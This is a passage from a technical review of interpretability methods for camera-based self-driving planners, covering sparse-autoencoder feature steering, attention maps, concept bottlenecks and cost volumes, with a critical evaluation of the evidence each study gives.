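Another complication is that the traffic-light head gives its highest score when there is no traffic light. The highest-scoring scenes therefore show little about how the planner recognises a red light, and the lowest-scoring scenes are more useful. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that future planners should predict violations instead, so that a high activation would mean the planner had detected one.

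Motzkus and Bernhard removed one input at a time from the iPad planner and checked which features changed. Removing the rear camera changed none of them, and they found no measurable gradient from the output back to that camera. This is strong evidence that iPad ignored its rear camera on these data, although the raw activations would have shown the same thing without a dictionary. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that other planners trained on NAVSIM may behave similarly. That seems doubtful as a general rule, because Kirby and colleagues found that DrivoR's scoring used the rear camera in some situations.

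### Suppressing three features

Motzkus and Bernhard also used the dictionary to change how GTRS drives. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several scoring heads. Features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it and also had a marked influence on several heads. Motzkus and Bernhard set all three features to zero in every scene and measured the result with the overall score from NAVSIM's second version.

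| Version of GTRS | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Original, without an autoencoder | 0.524 |
| With the chosen autoencoder (256 features, 64 active) | 0.496 |
| The same, with three features suppressed | 0.593 |
| With a larger autoencoder (1,024 features, 128 active), nothing suppressed | 0.552 |

The score for staying on the drivable area rose from 0.746 to 0.875, and the score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 0.918 to 0.972. Progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538. Traffic-light compliance hardly changed because it was already 0.999.

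These numbers are strong evidence that the three features affect which paths GTRS chooses, but much weaker evidence that suppressing them improves driving. Suppressing them raised the score by 0.096 over the version with the unmodified autoencoder, but by only 0.069 over the original planner. The larger autoencoder raised the score by 0.028 with no features suppressed, so part of such a gain can come from passing the activations through an autoencoder. Even among autoencoders that explained at least 98% of the variance in the activations, the overall score ranged from 0.418 to 0.552, a wider spread than the gain from suppressing the three features.

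Motzkus and Bernhard don't state whether they chose the features on data separate from the scenes used for evaluation. If they used the same scenes, the improvement may be partly specific to those scenes. They also report no comparison with suppressing three random features or three equally influential ones. That comparison would be particularly useful because the altered planner is more cautious, and many different disturbances might have that effect. They don't name the three features either, so the experiment corrects behaviour without explaining what was wrong.

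### What changes when someone steers a feature

Gagvani and colleagues' planner uses a single front camera. Its internal summary of the scene, called the query, starts with the car's past motion and the route instruction, and four transformer blocks then add visual information. The team trained a dictionary on the query after each block and focused on the last block.

The researchers set aside features that fired very rarely or in more than half of the scenes, which left 258. Linking features that tended to fire together produced four groups of 64, 36, 34 and 27 features. One group was most active in scenes where the car was driving slowly or standing still with an instruction to go straight, another where it was turning left, a third where it was driving fast and straight, and the fourth where it was turning right. Assigning every scene to its most active group recovered the route instruction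 (straight, left or right) with 98.3% accuracy.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the route instruction is one of the planner's inputs and can be read there with perfect accuracy. Always guessing "straight" would also be right in roughly 78% to 89% of scenes, judging by the separate accuracies of 99.8% for straight, 92.9% for left and 86.4% for right. The result strongly supports a more modest claim, that the dictionary preserves the instruction and that features connected with it fire together, even though the grouping method never received the instruction. But it is little evidence of what the planner has extracted from the camera images.

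A second experiment measured how much the camera image affects the features. The team combined each of 9,000 images with three route instructions and two histories of motion, one for a stationary car and one for a car moving steadily, then split the variance of the features by source. The image alone accounted for 14.3%, and its interactions with the other inputs for another 18.5%. The remaining 67% or so came from the instruction and the motion. The image's contribution is strong evidence that the features contain more than a copy of the other two inputs. However, the shares depend on the combinations tested, and a feature can be important even if it contributes little variance. For example, a feature that fires only for red lights would add little variance but could still determine whether the car stops.

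To steer a feature, the team increased its activation in steps and ran the rest of the planner:

$$z_j' = \max(0,\; z_j + \alpha s_j), \qquad \alpha \in \{0,\ 0.5,\ 1,\ 2\}$$

The scale $s_j$ depends on how strongly the feature normally fires and how much this varies. The researchers tested each feature in the 64 scenes where it was most active. Feature 137 had the most consistent effect on braking, which increased in all of its test scenes. This is unexpected because the feature belongs to the group labeled as driving fast and straight. The feature may be related to slowing down from high speed, or amplifying it may push the activations beyond anything the planner encountered in training, and the label alone isn't enough to tell which.

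The most interesting test for the braking scene combines steering with edited images. If turning a green light red makes a feature fire more, and that feature helps to stop the car, then amplifying the feature without changing the image should also increase braking. For the features that responded most to red lights, added stop signs and added pedestrians, the two effects had the same direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation between their sizes was 0.172, so one effect explains only about 3% of the variation in the other. This is weak support for the claim that the features that respond to a red light also make the car brake. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that some visually responsive features don't have a clear corresponding effect on braking.

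Observing which features accompany braking in unedited scenes was no better at predicting the direction of the steering effect, with 57% agreement. For the curvature of the path, agreement was only 40%. Naming a feature after the behaviour it accompanies is therefore risky, and a name such as "braking feature" should be based on a steering test.

Finally, the team used the features to correct the planner's scores. They trained a small adapter to predict the error in the score of each of the 50 candidate paths, then chose the path with the best corrected score. This reduced the average distance from the human driver's path by 3.44%. An adapter that received the raw activations instead of the features reduced it by 2.74%, or 80% as much. An adapter with an encoder of the same size, trained from scratch for the task, reduced it by 2.86%.

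The average error is 1.40 metres, so 3.44% is about 5 centimetres, and the advantage of the features over the raw activations is about 1 centimetre. The results support the claim that the layer contains information the planner's scorer doesn't fully use, and this claim doesn't depend on the dictionary. The evidence that the features are a better form of that information is weak. The team used the error on the validation data to decide when to stop training and then reported results on the same data, which may make all three adapters look better than they are. They also give a single result for each adapter, so the difference could be within the normal variation between training runs.

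### Where feature readings go wrong

A feature can memorise a place, because NAVSIM contains several scenes from the same drive and some from the same location on different days. If the light at one junction happened to be red in every recording, a feature that responds to the building on the corner would look like a red-light feature. Motzkus and Bernhard tested for this by training a classifier to identify the drive from the features, and gave dictionaries a lower score if it succeeded. They worry that larger dictionaries leave more room for memorising, which is one reason they chose 256 features even though 1,024 gave a better driving score. Another precaution is to check where a feature's top scenes were recorded before naming it.

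Many features remain unnamed. Motzkus and Bernhard consider it generally infeasible to list the meaning of every feature. In Gagvani and colleagues' planner, only 161 of the 384 features belong to one of the four labelled groups, and the features with the most dependable effects on sideways movement and curvature are not among them. An explanation that lists only named features may therefore leave out the ones that mattered most.

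The dictionary can also lose information. The autoencoder that Motzkus and Bernhard chose reproduces 99.5% of the variance in GTRS's activations, yet inserting it lowered the driving score. Much of the variance may come from things that differ widely between scenes, such as speed, while a distant red light could be part of the missing 0.5%. Failing to find a red-light feature therefore doesn't show that the planner has no information about the light. In tests that change a single feature, it helps to add back the part the autoencoder missed, so that the planner receives its original activations apart from that feature.

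Another weakness is that labels are based on only a few scenes. Gagvani and colleagues labelled each group from the 50 scenes that activated it most, less than 0.05% of the 106,360 validation scenes. They also built each label only from the most common route instruction and whether the car was faster or slower than average, so no group could have been labelled "red light", whatever its features responded to. The group for slow, straight driving might well cover both waiting at lights and being stuck in traffic. A stricter procedure would be to write down the label first, then use it to predict how strongly the feature activates in new scenes, including those where activation is moderate.

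The heat maps that researchers use to support a label can also be misleading. Motzkus and Bernhard computed maps for single features with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. They found that GTRS's convolutional layers produced heat at the centre of the image that could hide the real signal.

Neither study let the car act on the network's altered output. Gagvani and colleagues state this as a limitation. Motzkus and Bernhard write of improved closed-loop behaviour, but they tested on NAVSIM, which they describe as open-loop. Closed-loop testing matters for their altered planner because a planner that makes less progress could stop too often or fail to drive off again, as some cloned networks do in simulators. Research on robots has gone further. *SteerAct* (2026) compares successful and failed attempts at a task, picks the sparse feature that best separates them, and uses that feature's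 activation over time to control the steering during an attempt. As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable test for a camera-based driving network, or a replication or critique of either study.

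## Building visual attention into the driving network

A developer who can still change the network can have it weight the regions of the image as it computes its output. These weights form an attention map, which needs no separate calculation. Although the weights take part in the computation, the map may not faithfully show how much each region affects the driving. A weight determines only how much of a region's features the network passes on, and the region's effect also depends on what those features contain and what later layers do with them.

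### How soft attention works

Suppose the network has turned an image into feature vectors $x_1, \dots, x_L$, one for each of $L$ regions. A small trained layer gives each region a score $e_i$. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the network uses these weights to add up the vectors:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{L} \exp(e_j)}, \qquad y = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \alpha_i x_i$$

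The later layers receive $y$ in place of the separate regions. Researchers call this soft attention because every region keeps some weight. Ordinary gradient-based training works for soft attention, whereas hard attention, which picks some regions and drops the rest, typically needs reinforcement learning.

Take four regions from the braking scene, and let each feature be a single number that adds to a braking signal:

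| Region | Score | Attention weight | Feature | Weight times feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 2 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Stopped car | 1 | 0.22 | 4 | 0.90 |
| Road | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Buildings | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

The light is marked almost three times as strongly as the car on the map, yet the car contributes 60% of the braking signal of 1.51. If removing an object sets both its score and its feature to zero, removing the car lowers the signal to 0.71. Removing the light, the brightest region on the map, would make the network brake harder, raising the signal to 1.90, because the weights must still add up to 1 and much of the light's share goes to the car.

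### A steering network with attention

In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) added soft attention to a steering network. They used the same five convolutional layers as PilotNet, which turn an 80-by-160-pixel image into a 10-by-20 grid with 64 numbers at each position. An LSTM, a layer that carries a memory from frame to frame, uses these features and its memory to compute the attention weights and predict $1/r$.

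The researchers kept the 200 weighted vectors side by side, as 12,800 numbers, instead of adding them up as the usual formula does, because this made the predictions more accurate. It also makes the attention weights harder to interpret, since the next layer can treat every position differently. A position with an attention weight of 0.01 can affect the steering as much as one with 0.5 if the next layer multiplies its vector by numbers 50 times as large.

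Kim and Canny used about 16 hours of driving data: seven from the company Comma.ai, eight from the online school Udacity and one from a Hyundai research centre. They left out all frames in which the car was moving slower than one metre per second, so their maps can help explain how the network steers, but not why a car stays stopped at a red light.

The average steering errors on test data, in degrees, were:

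| Network | Comma.ai | Hyundai | Udacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers, no attention | 2.54 | 1.27 | 4.12 |
| LSTM, no attention | 2.58 | 1.57 | 4.15 |
| LSTM with attention, three settings | 2.44–2.56 | 1.18–1.25 | 4.15–4.19 |

The three settings differ in how strongly training encourages the network to spread its attention over the image. Kim and Canny conclude that attention doesn't make the control less accurate. That conclusion is fair for these recordings, but all the tests were open-loop.

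The more important part of their work is a second stage, which checks the map:

1. Draw 500 random points from the attention maps of consecutive frames, with more points where attention is high.
2. Group points that lie close together into "blobs".
3. Draw an outline around each blob, set the pixels inside it to zero and run the network again.
4. Keep the blob if the steering error rises, and discard it if masking has no effect.

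Most of the blobs in the unfiltered map had no effect (62% in the Comma.ai data and 58% in the Hyundai data). Kim and Canny attribute this to the attention stage having to pass on anything that might matter, such as bushes where road signs often stand. Later layers then filter out whatever doesn't.

The filter masks one blob at a time, so it may discard both lane lines if either one alone is enough to steer by. It also tests only places where attention is high, so it can't find an influential region that the map missed. Finally, it measures the steering error rather than the output. If masking a blob moves the steering from two degrees too far left to two degrees too far right, the error stays the same, and the filter discards the blob despite the four-degree change.

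### Other ways to shape the map

In *Explaining autonomous driving with visual attention and end-to-end trainable region proposals*, Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023) put attention on boxes rather than on a grid of small cells, which don't correspond to objects. They compared a fixed grid of 48 boxes with two networks that place about 100 boxes to suit each image. The best of these, a spatial transformer, learns where to put its boxes and how large to make them from the driving data alone. Each route instruction has its own attention layer, so the attention map for turning left can differ from the one for going straight.

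This network also keeps its weighted regions side by side. When the researchers shuffled the order of the fixed boxes, the network completed only 12% of one-turn trips, down from 95%. The later layers had learned to treat each box according to its place in the list, so an attention weight alone can't show how much a box mattered.

They prefer their maps to those of post-hoc methods such as integrated gradients, which mostly marked the road surface. But they applied the post-hoc methods to a different network that had no attention and may really have steered by the road surface.

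Their attention maps were of some use in finding failed trips. The researchers trained a network to compress and reconstruct the maps, and treated poor reconstructions as a sign of trouble. On 600 trips, half of them failures, the area under the precision-recall curve was 71.5% with attention maps and 50.1%, about chance, with camera images. But average precision, which summarises the same curve and is usually similar, was only 56.2% with attention maps, so it's hard to judge how well the method works.

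Waymo researchers tried to make attention more selective. For *Attentional Bottleneck*, Kim and Bansal (2020) worked with ChauffeurNet, a network that receives a top-down drawing of lanes, lights and vehicles and no camera images. Ordinary attention marked nearly everything that could be relevant. They therefore compressed the attended features from all positions into one short vector, which leaves less room for unimportant details. They measured how concentrated a map is by its entropy:

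$$S(\alpha) = -\sum_i \alpha_i \log \alpha_i$$

The weights in the four-region example have an entropy of 1.05, while four equal weights would have the maximum, 1.39. The bottleneck produced maps with much lower entropy. Such maps are easier to read, but entropy doesn't measure whether the attention is on the right parts of the image.

Some information, such as lane layout, doesn't compress well, so the network also receives it directly, bypassing the bottleneck. ChauffeurNet's drawing of the road includes stop signs and crosswalks. If the network also gets these directly, it can respond to a stop sign that the attention map doesn't highlight. Kim and Bansal criticise an earlier design that applied attention to detected objects, because its network also received the whole scene, but their own design has a milder form of the same problem. They add that camera images can't be divided this way,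 because different parts of the scene share neighbouring pixels.

In one of their examples, similar to the braking scene, turning a red light green moved the attention from the light to the vehicles ahead. They take this as a sign that the network focuses on the correct cues. The example shows that attention responds to the colour of the light, but the vehicles may still have had an influence while the light was red. In the four-region example, the car had the larger effect despite its smaller attention weight. Some maps also failed to mark oncoming lanes at a junction, and Kim and Bansal acknowledge that they can't tell whether the network ignored those lanes or the map failed to show their influence.

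Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, leave the attention alone and train the network's feature maps to be active in different places. If $m^l_p$ is the activation of feature map $l$ at position $p$, and $\bar f_l$ is that map's average activation, their extra loss is

$$\hat s^{\,l}_p = \frac{\exp(m^l_p)}{\sum_q \exp(m^l_q)} \cdot \frac{\bar f_l}{\max_c \bar f_c}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = -\sum_p \max_l \hat s^{\,l}_p$$

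With two equally active feature maps and two positions, the loss is −1.0 if both maps have the values 0.9 and 0.1. If one map has 0.9 and 0.1 and the other has 0.1 and 0.9, the loss is −1.8, so training favours maps that differ.

To see the effect, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn computed heat maps with EigenCAM, which marks the dominant pattern in the last layer's features. Like VisualBackProp, it doesn't use the network's output. The heat covered between 27% and 33% of the area of pedestrians, vehicles, traffic lights and similar objects, up from between 6% and 9%. They interpret this as a stronger focus on what matters, but the share of the heat that fell on these objects stayed at 1% to 2%, which suggests that the hot area simply became several times larger.

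They also report that the amount of heat now correlates positively with the network's two steering signals (0.12 and 0.19), where it used to correlate negatively (−0.22 and −0.06). But the sign of the steering value only separates left from right, so a positive correlation is no better than a negative one, and the old correlation was stronger for one of the two signals.

Attention can also learn from labelled images. Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, used the CARLA simulator to draw a mask over everything in each training image that a driver should watch: vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road edges. They worked with CIL++, a transformer that drives with three cameras. Their extra loss is small when the average attention $\bar A$ in the last attention layer matches the mask $M$, with both scaled to add up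 to 1 (and leaving out two small constants):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}} = \sum_j M_j \log \frac{M_j}{\bar A_j}$$

The network needs the masks only during training.

### The cost in driving quality

If readable maps made a car drive worse, developers would have a good reason to avoid them. In simulation, the opposite seems to happen:

| Design | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention on boxes (Cultrera and colleagues) | Trips completed in an unfamiliar town | 43.5% | 72.5% |
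| Diverse feature maps (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn) | CARLA driving score | 53.1 | 61.9 |
| Attention trained on masks, 14 hours of data (Porres and colleagues) | Trips completed | 41.3% | 79.3% |
| The same, 55 hours of data | Trips completed | 70.0% | 73.3% |

Kim and Bansal found that ordinary attention increased the error of ChauffeurNet's planned path. With the bottleneck, the error was slightly smaller than without any attention.

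These gains are hard to attribute to attention itself. Cultrera and colleagues compared their network with one that has no boxes, so the improvement could come from dividing the image into boxes rather than from weighting them. Giving every box the same weight would have been a better control. Porres and colleagues used masks that give the network extra information about what is in the image, which matters most when data are scarce. With 55 hours of data, the difference in completed trips is smaller than the variation between runs, although the score for avoiding infractions still rose from 0.51 to 0.70.

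Mirzaie and Rosenhahn also report a rise from 58.6 to 70.7 on the official CARLA leaderboard. The 58.6 is from their reproduction of TCP, the network they started from. TCP's developers reported 69, so the improvement over the original may be very small. On the smaller set of routes, red-light violations fell from 0.04 to 0.01 per kilometre, but stop-sign violations rose from 0.09 to 0.14.

So there is little evidence that these designs harm driving. But better driving is not evidence that the maps are faithful, because a change in training can improve a network for reasons unrelated to what its map shows.

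### Whether attention is an explanation

Researchers who study text have debated whether attention explains a network's decisions. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace examined recurrent networks that put attention on words to classify texts or answer questions. They compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word, and mostly found weak agreement. They also changed the attention weights of trained networks while keeping everything else fixed. Shuffling the weights often changed the output very little, and they could often find a very different set of weights that gave nearly the same output. They argued that if two contradictory sets of weights fit the same decision, neither can be called the reason for it.

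Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a network's attention weights can't vary freely, because they are trained together with the rest of the network. Replacing the weights by hand for a single text creates a combination that training might never produce. They instead trained whole networks to give the original outputs with attention as different as possible. This worked to some extent, but the new attention weights were less useful than the original ones when transferred to a simpler network. On some datasets, a network with equal, fixed weights did about as well as one with learned attention, in which case the attention map has little to explain.

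Wiegreffe and Pinter show that attention can contain real information about which words are useful for a task, which is enough for an engineer looking for something to investigate. But this doesn't establish that the map for one decision shows what caused that decision. Jain and Wallace's objection still stands on that question, and the blobs that Kim and Canny discarded support it.

An image region's features may also describe something outside the region. In a network with PilotNet's filter sizes and strides, each position in the last convolutional layer draws on a window of 61 by 61 pixels, but Kim and Canny's map displays that position as a patch of 8 by 8. A highlighted traffic light could therefore be highlighted because of the car beneath it. In a transformer, every layer lets each token take in information from all the others, so after a few layers a token that started as a patch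 of asphalt may contain information about the light and the car. Transformers normally also carry each token forward alongside the result of the attention step, so a token that receives almost no attention can still affect the output.

### Attention in models from 2026

These problems apply to DrivoR, the planner of Kirby and colleagues, but its design limits them in one way. DrivoR adds 16 extra tokens per camera, called registers, which collect information from the image patches through attention. The planning stages receive camera information only through these 64 registers. The planner scored almost as well on NAVSIM with the 64 registers (90.0) as with about 16,000 patch tokens (90.2).

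The published maps, however, show attention only in the last layer of the image encoder, while the registers collect information in every layer. The planner also has a second stage of attention, in which each candidate path draws on the registers. If the stopping path gives a weight of 0.3 to a register that has half its attention on the traffic light, multiplying the two gives 0.15. This product is at best a rough guide to the light's influence on the path, because it doesn't account for what the register contains.

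DrivoR's scoring is easier to explain than its path generation in one respect. The planner uses the car's past motion only to generate candidate paths, and the scorer receives only those paths and the registers. If the car stops because it was already slowing down, this should be visible in the candidates, which might all stop.

*ConDenseDrive* (2026) describes a planner that discards detail from patches that receive little attention. At selected layers, it averages the attention that each patch token receives from the registers, keeps the highest-scoring tokens, a fixed share of the total, and merges the rest into one. Later layers can't tell the merged patches apart, so a dark area on a map of these scores shows where the network has lost detail. The area may still have influenced the plan, because the registers may have absorbed information from it in earlier layers.

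*An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) combines attention with stated reasons. Its model takes one dashboard-camera image and predicts which of four actions apply (move forward, stop, turn left or turn right) and which of 21 reasons, but it doesn't drive. Each position gets its own weight between 0 and 1, and the weights don't have to add up to 1, so the light and the car in the four-region example could both have weights near 1 instead of competing. But the actions and the reasons use the same attended features, so a region with a high weight may have mattered only for the reasons.

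The model is "decision-aware" because the part that predicts reasons also receives the probabilities of the four actions. This should make the reasons fit the actions better. But because information flows from the action to the reason, a reason can fit the action perfectly without having influenced it. The researchers' new measure, the Joint F1 score, counts a prediction as correct only when both the action and the reason match the dataset's labels. This is stricter than scoring them separately, but it still measures plausibility.

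### Maps trained to look right

Several of CIL++'s developers also worked on the mask training, after trying and failing to interpret CIL++'s driving through such maps. They report that the maps are far from readable even when the model drives perfectly. This comes from experience rather than measurement, but it fits the evidence about mixing between tokens. Since a car can drive well with an unreadable map, a strange map is weak evidence of a fault.

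After mask training, the maps clearly outlined vehicles, pedestrians and lane markings, as expected, because the loss rewards this. The maps show that the training worked, but not what made the car brake.

In the braking scene, the mask marks both the light and the car, so the ideal map is the same for a network that brakes only for red lights as for one that brakes only for cars. The ideal map also gives large objects more attention than small ones. If the car fills 18 patches, the light fills two and nothing else is marked, 90% of the attention goes to the car. The masks leave out anything more than 20 metres away, or 40 metres in towns with multi-lane roads. Training therefore draws attention away from traffic lights beyond that distance, even if the network needs them.

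The loss applies only to the average attention in the last of four layers. The first three layers can still move information about the car into other patches, such as those showing road markings, before the network computes the attention shown in the map. Porres and colleagues compare driving scores and show example maps, but they don't test whether the marked regions determine the output, which would take a separate check such as a deletion test.

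Another useful test would be to train a second network with deliberately wrong masks that mark only sky and buildings. If that network drove just as well, the attention weights would matter little to the driving. If it drove much worse, the weights would matter, but the attention map still wouldn't show whether the car had stopped for the light or for the car ahead.

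## Making the network show its scene and its scoring of paths

A developer can also train the network to put out values with names, such as "red light: yes" or "vehicle ahead: 12 metres", on the way to its path. Anyone can compare such values with the scene, which is harder with a bright patch on an attention map. But how much they explain depends on where they sit in the network. There are two basic arrangements:

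```
Side output:   camera → internal features → path
                               ↓
                        displayed scene

Bottleneck:    camera → displayed scene → path
```

With a side output, the network computes both the display and the path from its internal features. With a bottleneck, the planning stage receives the displayed values and nothing else. If $h$ stands for the internal features, $y$ for the displayed values and $\tau$ for the path, then

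$$\text{side output: } y = r(h),\;\; \tau = g(h) \qquad\qquad \text{bottleneck: } y = r(h),\;\; \tau = g(y)$$

### Information that is present but not used

A side output added to a finished network is a probe. Even if it detects red lights very accurately, the car drives as before, because the side output doesn't feed into the planner. Training the side output and the planner together changes the network's features and may make the information easier to use, but it doesn't force the planner to use it.

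A bottleneck guarantees that if two camera images lead to the same displayed values, they also lead to the same path, so whatever made the car brake did so through those values. The planner may still ignore some of them in a particular scene, which is easy to check by changing a value and running the planner again.

A display that consists of boxes with positions and speeds leaves out useful information, such as brake lights and a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder. A planner that relies only on this display can't respond to either.

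Some bottlenecks also pass the planner information that the screen doesn't show. A screen may show "red light" whenever the probability exceeds 0.5, while the planner receives the exact number. If the two stages train together, the planner could learn to respond differently to 0.91 and 0.97, even though the screen shows the same thing for both. Other designs give the planner both the displayed outputs and the internal features, $\tau = g(y, h)$, so nothing guarantees that the plan depends only on what is displayed.

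### A drawing of the scene as the only input

ChauffeurNet, the Waymo network to which Kim and Bansal later added attention, has its bottleneck at the input. In *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), a separate perception system uses lasers and cameras to find road users and traffic lights. Software then draws the scene from above, in images that cover 80 by 80 metres. Road users appear as plain boxes, and the shade of a lane shows the state of its traffic light. Other images show the road layout, the speed limits, the route and the car's own past positions. The network uses all these images to predict ten positions for the car over the next two seconds.

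The drawing is the network's only input, but it can misrepresent the street. Red lights get the brightest shade and yellow lights a middle one, while green and unknown lights share a darker one. If the perception system can't tell that a light is red, the network gets the same drawing as for a green light. The network could then stop only for some other reason, such as the car in front.

The training losses reward closeness to the human driver's positions, heading and speed. Because the recordings contain no collisions, Bansal and colleagues also disturbed some of the recorded paths, so that a few of them ran into other vehicles or off the road, and penalised the overlap:

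$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{collision}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B_k(x,y)\,\text{Obj}_k(x,y)$$

Here $B_k(x,y)$ is the predicted probability that the car covers pixel $(x,y)$ at step $k$, $\text{Obj}_k$ is 1 where there is another road user and 0 elsewhere, and $W$ and $H$ are the image's width and height. The researchers hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples to guard against the copycat problem. They also had the network predict where other road users will go and which areas are road, because they believed these side outputs would help it generalise.

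In 20 simulated scenarios with a parked car in the way, the final version collided in 10%, while the simpler versions collided in about half. To test what the final version responds to, the researchers ran 20 scenarios with and without stop signs in the drawing, and 20 with and without other vehicles. The car behaved correctly every time, and they concluded that the network had learned to respond to the right features.

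This evidence is cleaner than that from most edited photographs, because deleting a box from a drawing leaves no shadow or red glow behind. But by the same formula as for crash-free miles, 20 scenarios without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. The tests also left out traffic lights, although the four versions of the braking scene would be easy to draw.

### Six values between the camera and the brake

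Sauer, Savinov and Geiger (2018), in *Conditional Affordance Learning for Driving in Urban Environments*, placed the bottleneck between the camera and the controller. Their network reduces the video from one front camera to six affordances, which are properties of the scene that limit what the car can do. The six are whether there is a red light, whether an obstacle requires an emergency stop ("hazard stop"), the latest speed sign, the distance to the vehicle ahead, the car's angle to the road and its distance from the centreline. A hand-written controller turns these values into steering, throttle and brake.

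The network learns the six values from labels rather than by copying a driver's actions, so it isn't strictly a clone. Its loss is the sum of three classification errors and three mean absolute errors. The CARLA simulator supplied the labels for about 240,000 images, so nobody had to label them by hand.

In an unfamiliar town with traffic, the system completed 64% of its trips, compared with 38% for a cloned network and 24% for a modular pipeline, even though it stopped at red lights and the other two ignored them. In the training town it only matched the clone, at 83%. In one kind of weather, tree shadows on the road disturbed the system's estimate of the car's distance from the centreline. The bottleneck passed this error straight on to the steering, and the car sometimes drifted off the street.

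Computing a separate Grad-CAM map for each affordance avoids mixing everything that affects the brake into one picture. For one hazard stop, the map highlighted a pedestrian's lower body, and for another, the shadow of a pedestrian who was not yet in the image. The map for "red light" highlighted the road's edges and roadside structures, where traffic lights usually stand.

As the last map shows, the bottleneck can't guarantee that a car braking for "red light" is responding to the signal itself. The network could have inferred "red light" from the look of a junction or a queue of stopped cars, so causal confusion can occur before the bottleneck as well as after it. The labels also define "red light" narrowly, as a red signal roughly 7 to 14 metres ahead and to the right, so "no red light" can be correct even when a red signal is 20 metres away.

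### Setting the light to green inside the network

Suppose this system approaches the junction at 30 km/h, gives the red light a probability of 0.97 and estimates that the stopped car is 12 metres ahead. The controller has five states and uses the first one that applies in this order: hazard stop, red light, over the speed limit, following and cruising. A hazard stop needs a probability above 0.7 and applies the brake fully, but it is labelled only for obstacles within about 8 metres, so the stopped car should not trigger one. The red-light state needs a probability above 0.9, so it applies and sets the brake to $0.2 \cdot v/30$, where $v$ is the speed in km/h, which gives 0.2.

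These rules are enough to work out what happens when someone overwrites the displayed values:

| Values in the bottleneck | Controller state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Light 0.97, car at 12 m | Red light | Brake at 0.2 |
| Light set to 0, car at 12 m | Following | Lower target speed because of the car |
| Light 0.97, distance set to 50 m (no car) | Red light | Brake at 0.2 |
| Light set to 0, distance set to 50 m | Cruising | Drive at the speed limit |

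Removing the stopped car does not change the braking, so the car is braking for the light. If the light had been green, the car would still have slowed for the stopped car.

If the stopped car is instead 6 metres away and the probability of a hazard stop is 0.9, the hazard stop takes priority. Changing the light to green then has no effect, even though the display correctly shows a red light. The same happens at 12 metres if the probability of a red light is only 0.85. The display might show "red light, 85%" while the car is slowing only for the vehicle ahead.

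When the display is a side output, overwriting it can't change the path, so the edit can't show what the planner relies on. An investigator has to change the internal features instead, as Jeon and colleagues did with their policy's representation of another vehicle.

If the planner receives both the display and the internal features, comparing two edits can show how much of a traffic light's influence bypasses the display. Suppose the braking strength is $0.2\,y + 0.8\,h$, where $y$ is the displayed light and $h$ is the trace of the light in the internal features, both 1 for red and 0 for green. When the light is red, overwriting the display with green lowers the braking from 1.0 to 0.8. Turning the light green in the camera image changes both $y$ and $h$ and lowers the braking to 0, so 80% of the light's influence bypasses the display. In a real network, the two effects may not simply add,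 and if either signal is enough for braking, overwriting the display alone will change nothing.

### The cost of a path as a sum over its points

A display of the scene doesn't show why one path beat another. Cost volumes are an early attempt to show this. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, built a network that receives laser scans and a detailed map. One branch puts out boxes around vehicles and their predicted movements. Another puts out a cost volume, a stack of seven top-down grids that cover the next three seconds. Each grid gives the cost $c^t$ of being at each place at time $t$. The cost of a path $s$ is the sum over its points, and the car drives the cheapest of many sampled paths:

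$$s^* = \arg\min_s \sum_t c^t(s^t)$$

If we count only the points after one, two and three seconds, and stopping costs 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 while driving on costs 1 + 4 + 30 = 35, most of the difference comes from the last point, just past the stop line. The reader can see where and when the cost of driving on becomes high, but not why, since either the red light or the stopped car could raise it. The next lane can help separate the two if it is empty and has the same red light, because a high cost past its stop line can't come from a car standing there.

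Nobody can label the correct cost of a place, so training compares the human driver's path with sampled alternatives:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{planning}} = \max_i \sum_t \big[\hat{c}^t - c_i^t + d_i^t + \gamma_i^t\big]_+$$

At time $t$, the human path has cost $\hat{c}^t$ and alternative $i$ has cost $c_i^t$. The brackets turn negative values into zero, so the loss is zero once the cost of every alternative exceeds that of the human path by a required margin. This margin grows with the distance $d_i^t$ between the two paths, and a penalty $\gamma_i^t$ is added to it if the alternative runs a red light or hits something.

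In open-loop tests, 0.78% of the planned paths led to a collision within three seconds, compared with 1.72% for a network that copied the human path directly. The copying network's paths were closer to the human driver's, with an error of 1.92 metres compared with 2.35.

The detected vehicles are a side output here. Zeng and colleagues report that the planner did worse when it wasn't trained to detect them, but the version without that training also lacked the penalty $\gamma$. Without the penalty, adding the vehicle labels lowered the collision rate only from 1.42% to 1.40%, though it lowered traffic violations from 3.85% to 3.26%. Adding the rule penalty then cut collisions to 0.78%, a much larger reduction than the labels gave.

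Sadat, Casas and colleagues (2020), in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan*, a team that included several of the same researchers, point out that such a planner might ignore its own detections. In their design, the network predicts the probability that each place will be occupied by a vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian, and the planner computes its safety cost from these probabilities:

$$f_o(\tau) = \sum_t \sum_k \Big( w_k\, o_k(\tau,t,0) + w_{kv}\, o_k(\tau,t,\lambda)\, v(\tau,t) \Big)$$

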